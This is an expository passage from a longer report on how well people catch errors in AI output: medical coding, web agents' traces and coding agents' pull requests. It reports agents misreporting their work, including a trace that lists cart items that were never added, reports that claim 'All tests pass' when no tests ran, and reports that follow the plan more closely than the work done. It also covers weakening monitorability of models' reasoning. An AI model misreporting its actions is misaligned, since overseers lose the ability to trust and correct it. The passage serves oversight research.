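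Other professionals have also done better with AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant helped people check whether debt cases met a list of legal requirements. Their accuracy rose by 6.0%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. *MKE-Coder* (2025) tested a tool that shows Chinese medical coders the evidence for each code it recommends. Coders with two to five years of experience were 3.35% more accurate with it than on their own. The tool's developers suggest that when the evidence fully supports a code, coders can skip the rest of the record. That saves time, but coders would miss any contrary evidence the tool had left out.

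The nearest figure to a correction rate comes from a Korean hospital where fixed rules, not an AI, pick out doubtful codes. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* reports that the rules flagged 576 of 17,138 items and that coders confirmed errors in 50 of the 576 (8.7%). Calculating the detection rate would also require a count of the errors among the 16,562 items that the rules did not flag.

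Some forecasts of what review can achieve assume this problem doesn't exist. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* simulates human review by replacing the AI's codes with the correct ones in every record a person reviews. This implies a detection rate of 100%, even for what it calls a near miss, a wrong code from the same small family as the correct one, such as M17.11 instead of M17.12.

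Hospitals are buying such tools with little outside evidence of their accuracy. The US government's audit office, GAO (2026), repeats one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy. According to HCC Buddy's *GAO*, the office also warns that accuracy may be hard to verify and that few independent studies exist.

### When reviewed labels become the reference

Measuring an agent's accuracy requires comparing its answers with reference answers. Codes that reviewers have already approved make poor references, because seeing the agent's codes led reviewers to choose codes closer to them.

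Suppose an agent assigns one code to each of 100 records. Coders who have not seen the agent's answers choose the same code for 70 of them. Of the other 30, the agent's code is a defensible alternative in 20 and wrong in 10. The agent is 70% accurate when measured against the coders' answers.

If the coders had reviewed the agent's codes instead, they might have kept 14 of the 20 alternatives and four of the ten errors. The approved codes would match the agent's on 70 + 14 + 4 = 88 records. The agent's measured accuracy would be 88%, although it had not improved.

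The 88% is arguably the fairer figure, because 90 of the agent's codes were defensible. But four errors now count as correct answers. If a new version of the agent gets those four right and changes nothing else, its score against the approved codes falls.

| Agent | Actual errors | Score against independent codes | Score against approved codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 70% | 88% |
| New version | 6 | 74% | 84% |

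A manager who trusted the approved codes would keep the worse version. A developer who used them as training data would also train the next model on those four errors.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the same effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the reference labels and adds fewer others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without help, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

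Inflation of this size does not always appear. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which ten certified coders at a Taiwanese hospital worked faster with AI. By the last month, they were using it for 91% of their records. The researchers then tested their models on records from the trial, where approved codes could be expected to favour the AI. Their best model scored 0.779, slightly less than the 0.798 it had scored on records from before the trial. The coders may have corrected the AI freely, or the newer records may have been harder, which would have hidden some inflation.

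### Coding without sight of the answer

The most direct remedy is an independent check on a random sample of records. Dai and colleagues report that manually coding a hospital stay in Taiwan takes 22 minutes on average, so 100 records would take about 37 hours. Double labelling, where two people code each record separately, would take about 73 hours. If the two disagree on 30 records and a senior coder spends 22 minutes resolving each one, the total rises to about 84 hours.

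If that work finds ten wrong records in 100, the agent's true error rate is probably between 6% and 17%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a bad agent, but a sample of 100 would probably miss a fault that affects one record in 500.

An independent coder can also find missing codes, which a reviewer who checks each code on the agent's list may never notice. In *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland*, researchers read patients' charts and found 302 cases of delirium, pneumonia, pressure ulcers and urinary infections. The hospitals' codes included only 31.8% of them. The study did not involve AI, but an agent that learned from such codes could easily leave out the same conditions.

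A third researcher in the Irish study read 100 of the charts without seeing the first reader's verdict. The two agreed on 90% of them about whether the chart contained a possible case. That sounds better than it is, because most charts contained none, and two readers who usually say "none" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

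The study reports a kappa of 0.74, which implies a chance agreement of about 62%. The readers therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. These figures mean little if both readers saw the same suggestion, since it can lead them to the same mistake.

In a variant that takes less work, the reviewer records their own answer before seeing the machine's. TinyFish describes this order for Paige Prostate, a tool that helps pathologists look for cancer. This order saves the reviewer no time on the first judgment, but it leaves a record of what they thought without help.

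In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments, each time giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The two diagnoses differed in 499 cases. The clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. In the 104 cases where they refused to switch, their final diagnosis was correct only 33 times. With an AI this accurate, keeping their own answer led to more errors than switching. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays also answered first. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so recording an answer first does not fully protect people from bad advice.

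### Where people themselves disagree

Even a fully independent reviewer needs a standard to judge by. ICD10monitor's *Why AI Tools Used in the Revenue Cycle Require Human Oversight* gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition, so competent coders can dispute whether a patient had it. Judgments also depend on who makes them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreements between groups of annotators on individual items. An adjudicator can choose between two answers, but the choice may only reflect the adjudicator's own habits.

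Shing and colleagues call such habits coding style, and show that much of it can be written down. They described each set of coders on ten scales, such as how many of a patient's other illnesses to include, and gave the description to a model. The model's average F1 score rose from 41.8 to 56.2 out of 100 without further training, although it did not rise for hospital inpatients. If a hospital agrees on its coding conventions before a check, it will have fewer disagreements to resolve, and those that remain are more likely to be real errors.

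Shing and colleagues attribute the disagreement that remained after their audit to style, because auditors had found every remaining code defensible. That explanation may be too generous. Calling a code defensible is close to calling it acceptable, and an auditor can do that without deciding which code is best. An audit of the codes on a list also doesn't check for missing ones, such as the quadriplegia code that one team left out.

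A reviewer who judges codes one at a time can also miss a consistent preference for the more expensive option. Shing and colleagues cite research by Geruso and Layton on private Medicare plans, which receive more money for patients with more serious diagnoses. The plans' members had diagnoses that made them look 6% to 16% more expensive to treat than they would have looked under traditional Medicare. Suppose that 100 records each allow two defensible codes, one of which pays $200 more. Independent coders choose the higher-paying code for 50 records, and an agent chooses it for 90. A reviewer could properly approve all the agent's codes, and only a comparison of the two totals would show that the insurer paid $8,000 more.

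## Finished web tasks: checking an answer from the agent's own record

A medical coder who checks an agent's codes can compare them with the patient's note, which the agent did not write. Someone who asks an agent to look something up on the web often has only the trace, the agent's own record of its work, to check the answer against. Reading the trace can be quicker than repeating the search, but the trace mostly shows what the agent did and noticed.

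*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each had 12 participants, all of whom worked at one large technology company and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. A panel next to the browser lists the agent's plan and each action, with summaries and screenshots.

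### Four visits to the aquarium

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, change its plan or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the correct answer.

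An example with invented prices shows why the estimate is hard to spot. Suppose an adult ticket costs $35, the five-year-old's ticket costs $25, the two-year-old gets in free and the annual passes cost $260. Four visits cost 4 × (35 + 35 + 25) = $380, so the passes save $120. If the agent guesses $32 for the child's ticket, four visits appear to cost $408 and the passes appear to save $148. The arithmetic is correct, the adult price matches the website, and $148 looks as sensible as $120.

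The guessed price is a hidden assumption, a choice the agent makes to fill a gap in the task or the evidence. It affects the answer without appearing in it. The aquarium task contained several such assumptions. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted a calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. With the invented prices, a resident discount of $5 a ticket would cut the saving from $120 to $60.

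The agent's assumption about residence seems to have depended on the layout of the website. The aquarium's site has a box that residents must tick, and the agent consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. A user who saw only the two answers would have no reason to suspect that they rested on opposite assumptions.

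We can't calculate a detection rate from the ten wrong answers, because the participants were also steering the agent, and sometimes it could not do what they asked. For example, it failed to get resident prices for the two participants who requested them. The other tasks went better, with participants and the agent getting one of nine pizza orders wrong and five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers.

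Some participants noticed a warning sign but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it".

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants had found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries. People imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information to tell, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

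The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made. People could still open the original trace.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
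|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People using the flowchart therefore missed most of the wrong answers. Many explained that the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another trusted an answer because the steps seemed logical.

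A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers often come from sensible processes too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and it follows a sensible process for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 95 / (95 + 85), or 53%. For the aquarium, the agent would look up the tickets, look up the passes, multiply by four and subtract. A careful person would do the same, and the flowchart could look identical whether the agent had found the child price or guessed it.

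Seeing the process does help when the agent has skipped a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. But a summary of steps can hide a mistake made within one of them. Developers risk missing such mistakes when they treat a coding agent's plan as proof of the work.

People were also reassured just by seeing that evidence was there. A participant who accepted a wrong answer said the display showed support "for all the criteria that I can think of". Others skipped some of the screenshots behind a claim but still believed they had checked thoroughly. Similar reasoning may explain why the physicians resisted fewer wrong recommendations when those recommendations came with a supporting source.

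The study explains these mistakes better than it ranks the summaries. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each summary also came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one hard task could explain much of the gap between the flowchart and the specification. People spent longer with the specification and opened the original trace more often, eight times versus four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from this extra reading, which busy reviewers might skip.

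### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

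People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the original. The researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy. But the study had few participants, and the 95% interval ran from a loss of about half a standard deviation to a gain of nearly one, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement or a harmful effect.

The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. The new display's two extra correct judgments came from right answers, which people rejected twice with the original display and never with the new one.

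Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment from one to seven.

| Judgment | Confidence with original display | Confidence with new display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the original display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. An organisation could have used that difference to send low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so the same rule would no longer identify the mistakes.

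Each figure for accepted wrong answers comes from only 11 judgments, some of which may be from the same person. The increase from 3.64 to 4.82 is 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Some increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks contributed to it. They prepared the display by hand and deliberately made it match the trace, even where the trace was wrong. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick that looked like the result of a check but only repeated the agent's claim. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. For example, someone could confirm that 4 × 102 is 408 without asking where the $32 for the child's ticket came from.

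When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the original, though this difference could be due to chance.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with another display. Their tool selects the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Fourteen people recruited at a university each checked four answers with this tool and four with an ordinary display of the answer and source links. They had access to the full list of the agent's steps in both.

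People who ended up with the correct answer were clearly faster with HANSEL, taking an average of 130 seconds compared with 168 with the ordinary display. They submitted correct answers in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 without. These small gains in accuracy could be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of seven.

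HANSEL also changed where people started checking. In about a quarter of the successful checks with the ordinary display, people went straight to a browser and did the task themselves, but nobody did this in the successful checks with HANSEL. Repeating the task was not a fully independent check, because people had already seen the agent's answer, but it could turn up pages the agent had missed. Making the agent's evidence easier to inspect may lead people to look less at anything else.

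### What a trace leaves out

A reviewer can inspect every page in a trace without learning about a page the agent never opened. This matters most when a task asks for "all" or "the cheapest" of something. In the tuna task, most of the failures happened because the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetiser examples, although their heading was visible. A reviewer could confirm that every recipe on the agent's list was a tuna appetiser with a working link and still not discover that others were missing.

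The participants in the third study were aware of this gap. All of them thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

Traces also record little about the options an agent did not take. A screenshot of the aquarium's ticket page might include the unticked box for residents, but only a reviewer who knew that the box affected the price would notice the error. Participants asked to see alternative routes and why the agent had not taken them. Listing every alternative would make an already long trace longer, so the display would have to show only the choices that could change the answer.

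A trace can record steps that never happened. One participant in the pizza task added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the error in seconds by opening the cart, but not by rereading the trace.

The logged commands in a trace are more trustworthy than the plan and the final report, because the software around the agent logs the commands automatically, while the agent writes the other two itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records in 5,851 sessions with coding agents. On average, a final report referred to about one logged action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions, too many to list in a report. A sparse report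 was also a weak sign of problems, because reports left out only slightly more in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code.

The more serious problem is a reported result that the log does not support. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the log contained searches through the test files and no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read the logs behind 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support for only 36. Logs would probably support a larger share of the claims that are easier to match, so this is not an error rate for reports in general.

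When an agent departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more closely than the actual work. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else. These results come only from coding agents, but a web agent that plans to check three shops and checks only two could similarly report that it checked three.

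Future traces may also contain less of the agent's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A trace from such a model would still list the pages it opened, but it might not contain the sentence that showed an older model had guessed the child price.

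### Displays that still look promising

The list of requirements and assumptions remains the best starting point, mainly because it can show what is missing. One participant preferred it to the other summaries because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the others made the answer look more certain than the evidence justified. The family would know exactly what to look up if the list included the line "child price not found, estimated at $32".

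In these studies, however, the researchers wrote the lists. A working product would need software to identify the assumptions, and an agent that doesn't realise it has assumed something is unlikely to report it. Two participants sensibly became suspicious when a list contained few or no assumptions. The display could also show green ticks only for requirements that something other than the agent had checked.

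HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to select its evidence. In a test on 96 tasks, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary for checking the answer. Its main advantage over screenshots is that the reviewer can change the agent's search. In one task, the agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the reviewer could correct the location on the live page while keeping the other filters.

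A lack of evidence pages can also be informative. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that named the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum from its general knowledge rather than from any web page. HANSEL would have no pages to show for that answer, whereas a fluent explanation might have hidden that it had no source.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the display mark any result the agent claims if no action in the log could have verified it. This would catch "All tests pass" when no tests had run, but not a test that ran and checked the wrong thing, so it suits missing steps better than poor judgments. When the agent has made several changes, Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing the completed batch together, which would let a shopper compare the whole cart with the whole order.

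Both groups of display researchers also propose cognitive forcing, making people think about a specific point before they can accept an answer. A display could ask the family which day they plan to visit and where they live before it shows the saving. The family would then know which assumptions to look for. Neither group has tested this on agents' finished work, and people may come to click through these questions as they do other prompts.

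### What a larger trial should measure

A larger trial should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because overall accuracy can rise without people catching any more errors, as it did in the third study (from 73% to 77%). It should also compare how confident people are when they approve correct answers and when they approve wrong ones, because an increase in confidence is harmless if people become surer only when they are right.

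The trial would need many more judgments. If a new display raised the detection rate from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 wrong answers per display, compared with 24 in the third study, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would need more than 1,000 to detect a rise from 54% to 60%. These figures are for independent judgments, and researchers would need more if each person judged several answers or many people judged the same few tasks.

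Errors should also be rarer than in these studies, where half or more of the answers were wrong. If one answer in 20 were wrong, people would have to judge 2,800 answers per display to see 140 errors. At the pace of the third study, that would take nearly 180 hours per display, which a large software company could easily fund.

The tasks should include hidden assumptions, incomplete searches and false records of completed steps, with separate results for each. A live page may help a reviewer correct a bad search but do little about a guessed price. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a useful model for the design, gave 36 people correct, silently flawed and visibly failing work from a coding agent and tracked where they looked. Eye tracking could show whether a reviewer overlooked the evidence or saw it and accepted the answer anyway.

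Some people should also do the task without the agent, to show whether checking its answer saves time. Many participants in the third study redid much of the task in their own browsers, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

A new trial should use current agents as well. The answers came from GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and today's best models would probably get some of those tasks right. Their remaining errors could be harder to spot, so reviewers might no longer catch 54% of them. The trial should also include people who don't work at a technology company, since someone who has never used an agent may not know that it can give an estimate when it fails to find a price.

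## Agent-written software: reviewing code one did not write

A developer checking a coding agent's work can read and run all of the code, whereas someone checking a web agent's answer often has little besides the agent's own record. But a program that works on every input anyone has tried can still fail on others.

On the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer or an agent proposes edits to a program's files by opening a pull request, which shows the removed and added lines in a view called a diff. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In a code review, another developer reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. If the maintainers, who run the project, accept the change, they merge it into the main version.

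Reviews used to be much slower. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code in a meeting. Fagan reported that in some cases these inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Later research found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, and many projects dropped the meetings. Today automated tests usually run first, and reviewers comment online when they have time.

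This kind of review of an agent's work falls between prior approval and post-hoc review, because the agent has already written the code but the reviewer can still keep it from reaching users.

### A one-line change to the hire charge

A tool-hire shop's software charges customers for each day between collecting a tool and returning it. Customers who return a drill on the day they collect it therefore pay nothing, so the owner asks an agent to charge everyone for at least one day. The agent replaces one line:

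```
- days = (returned - collected).days
+ days = max(1, (returned - collected).days)
  return days * daily_rate
```

The new line uses the number of days or 1, whichever is larger. The agent also adds a test in which a customer collects a $30-a-day drill on Monday, returns it the same day and owes $30. An older test checks that a rental from Monday to Thursday costs $90. The full test suite passes.

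However, when a customer cancels a booking, another part of the software sets the return date to the collection date so that the charge is zero. After the agent's change, customers who cancel pay for one day. With 40 cancellations a month, the shop wrongly takes $1,200.

No test covers cancellations, and the code that handles them is in a file the agent didn't edit, so it doesn't appear in the diff. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees exactly what the owner asked for. To find the error, the reviewer would have to ask what else in the software can produce a hire of zero days. Jarmak (2026) likewise notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that even when the tests pass and the diff is compact, the reviewer may not know whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters.

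### Distance from the code

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most used agents daily. The developers talked about post-hoc review more than any other kind of oversight.

Many developers felt distant from code they had not written. One called their understanding of it "very surface level" and had spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Another compared reading the code to reading someone else's handwriting. Developers have always had this problem with colleagues' code, but agents produce far more unfamiliar code.

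The distance matters because people learn about a program by writing it. A developer who had to work out the hire charge might have looked up how the shop records a hire and come across cancellations. A reviewer can read the finished line without looking up how hires are recorded.

Corrections add to the review work because an agent asked to fix one thing may also edit others, so developers feel they have to review the whole change again. Suppose the reviewer at the tool-hire shop does notice the cancellation problem, and the agent fixes it by leaving the return date blank for cancelled bookings. Cancellations are free again, but the stock page treats a blank return date as a tool that is still out, so it shows fewer drills than the shop has. A reviewer who checks only that cancellations are free will miss this new error.

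The developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This seems sensible as long as the prototype doesn't later become the product.

### Trusting plans and passing tests

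Even careful developers can't read everything closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that they rely on four shortcuts: trusting the agent's plan, trusting passing tests, skimming, and trusting the agent in areas they don't know well.

Developers often agree a plan with the agent and then treat it as an accurate account of what the agent did. One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and objected only if something in it looked wrong. This is a good way to judge a design, since a plan is short and a bad approach is easiest to reject before the agent has built it. But agents don't always follow their plans, and their final reports can resemble the plan more closely than the work, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. One developer who used detailed plans had also seen an agent make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. A plan can also be incomplete. The tool-hire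 shop's plan would include "charge for at least one day", and the agent did that, so checking the code against the plan would not reveal what the plan had left out.

Passing tests are better evidence because they come from running the software. One developer found test results much easier to review than code. Another argued that nobody needs to read the code if people check the tests and the tests capture everything the product should do. That is right in principle, and it can work for narrow tasks, such as converting dates between formats, where tests can cover every kind of input. The approach fails when the tests miss a case, and an agent that overlooks cancellations when writing the code will probably also overlook them when writing the tests.

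Some tests don't check the change they accompany. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agent-written fixes for slow software, all merged by maintainers. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. This can happen because slow code can still give correct answers, but such tests can't show that the fix made anything faster. Nine of the 30 merged fixes brought no significant improvement or made performance worse, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

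Reviewers can detect the first of these problems by running the new test on the old code. The tool-hire shop's same-day test correctly fails on the old code, which charges $0 instead of $30. This failure shows that the test is relevant to the request, but reviewers learn nothing from it about cancellations.

### Skimming and trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas

Developers also skim the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries. One looked at the name and inputs of each function and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, and it may be enough for a throwaway prototype. It is much less likely to reveal a wrong condition in an ordinary-looking line. A diagram from the agent will also leave out any connection that the agent overlooked.

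Only 25% of the 116 respondents to a survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The 99.1% figure isn't very informative, since most developers could probably say the same of a colleague's code. More usefully, careful readers reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). This fits the idea that reading helps, but the answers depend on memory, and careful readers may give their agents easier work.

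Developers tended to trust the agent more when they knew less themselves. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This trust is reasonable if the result is easy to test and undo, or if a colleague who knows the area also reads the code. It is risky for code that handles passwords or payments, because the reviewer may see a fault without recognising it, and reading more slowly would help little.

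Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents produce too much for anyone to inspect in full, so developers aim for a review that is good enough and accept that some errors will get through. The researchers do not settle which shortcuts are worth keeping and which are too dangerous.

This defence of each shortcut is fair, but a developer who uses all four may feel safer than they are. At the tool-hire shop, the plan is sensible, the tests pass, a skim finds nothing odd, and a reviewer who has never worked on cancellations has no reason to doubt the change. The plan, the code and the new test all rest on the same incomplete understanding of the software, so the checks all miss the same error.

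Interviews can't show how often this happens. The participants were also enthusiastic users at well-resourced companies who mostly gave their agents small tasks, so developers elsewhere may have a harder time.

### Experiments with planted faults

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came close to measuring how many faults developers find in AI-written code. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before modern coding assistants existed, and the researchers had planted faults in it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and each of these passages carried the label for some participants but not for others.

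Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how thoroughly someone scans a page, did not change. Most (20 of 32) said they applied the same criteria to both kinds of code. The researchers did not score how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The study suggests that a label draws reviewers' attention, which is slightly more encouraging than the result for the Greek teachers, whose grades were no more accurate when they thought an AI had done the grading.

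In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked on programming problems with AI-written code into which the researchers had inserted small, realistic bugs. The students eventually solved the problem in 89.57% of sessions, some of which took several attempts, so this figure isn't the rate at which they detected the bugs.

In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of agents' code as subjects for future controlled studies. Until researchers publish more such studies, estimates of what developers miss have to rely on less direct evidence.

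### Agents' changes in public projects

Some of that evidence comes from public projects on GitHub. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests, mostly from 2025, that lists which coding agent opened each one.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes by agents. For 61.4% of them, GitHub had no record of any review, and AI did all the reviewing for more than half of the rest. Only about 16% had a review from a person. It would be easy to conclude that people wave agents' code through, but the comparison with people's changes in the same projects is much closer:

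| Review in projects with both kinds of change | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these projects, people reviewed agents' changes about as often as they reviewed one another's. Projects where reviews are rare therefore account for much of the 61.4%. Some of their owners may read an agent's code on their own computers without leaving a record. The table also counts a comment such as "looks good to me" as a review. About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's changes.

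Some merges on GitHub happen too quickly for a proper review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that maintainers merged 57% of agents' changes intended to speed up software and 65% of people's. Among merged changes, the median time to merge was 0.03 hours (about two minutes) for agents' changes and 2.65 hours for people's. When reviewers do discuss a change, AI-written code can take more work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

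Acceptance also varies widely by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 83% of changes from OpenAI's Codex, 43% from GitHub Copilot and 76% from people. Users may give different agents different work, so these rates are not a clean ranking of quality.

### Faults that came to light after merging

If reviewers miss more errors in agents' code, developers should have to repair it more often. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether a later change corrected each merged change within 30 days. They found such a fix for 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's over the same period. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4.

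Reviewers would have had trouble predicting which changes would need fixing, because the information available at merging was nearly the same for changes that later needed a fix and those that didn't. The number of commits, the separate batches of edits that make up a change, was a partial exception. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix.

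Kraishan's results are more favorable to agents. Developers reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes within 90 days of merging, compared with 11.5% of people's changes and 14.5% of changes by another agent, Devin. The reversal rates for the three other agents did not differ clearly from the rate for people. Kraishan looked for any apparent reversal that touched a change's main file, so some of the reversals counted may have undone someone else's work.

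Codex had the lowest reversal rate in this study, but in the other study it had the highest rate of later fixes among the five agents. Perhaps its faults were more often small enough to fix than serious enough to require reversing the whole change. Both studies cover agents from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may do better.

Neither measure includes faults that nobody has noticed. The error in the hire charge would count as a later fix only if a customer complained, someone traced the complaint to that one line, and a developer corrected it within a month. These rates are therefore minimums, and they probably leave out the errors that look most plausible.

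### Changes that pass the tests but fail the review

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, gives an AI agent real problems from open-source Python projects and runs tests on its solutions. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the changes.

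The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as its baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model's adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

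Some of the rejected changes solved the wrong problem or broke other parts of the program, but others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejection does not always mean a bug. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The result is still good evidence that tests miss many problems that reviewers have to find. *SWE-Gate* (2026) supports this with a different method, turning maintainers' past requests into separate tests. Many of the agents' repairs that worked as intended failed these tests, for example by breaking compatibility.

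Experienced maintainers would approve 68% of the changes their own projects had accepted, so an agent's change may pass or fail review partly because of who reads it.

### AI reviewers since 2024

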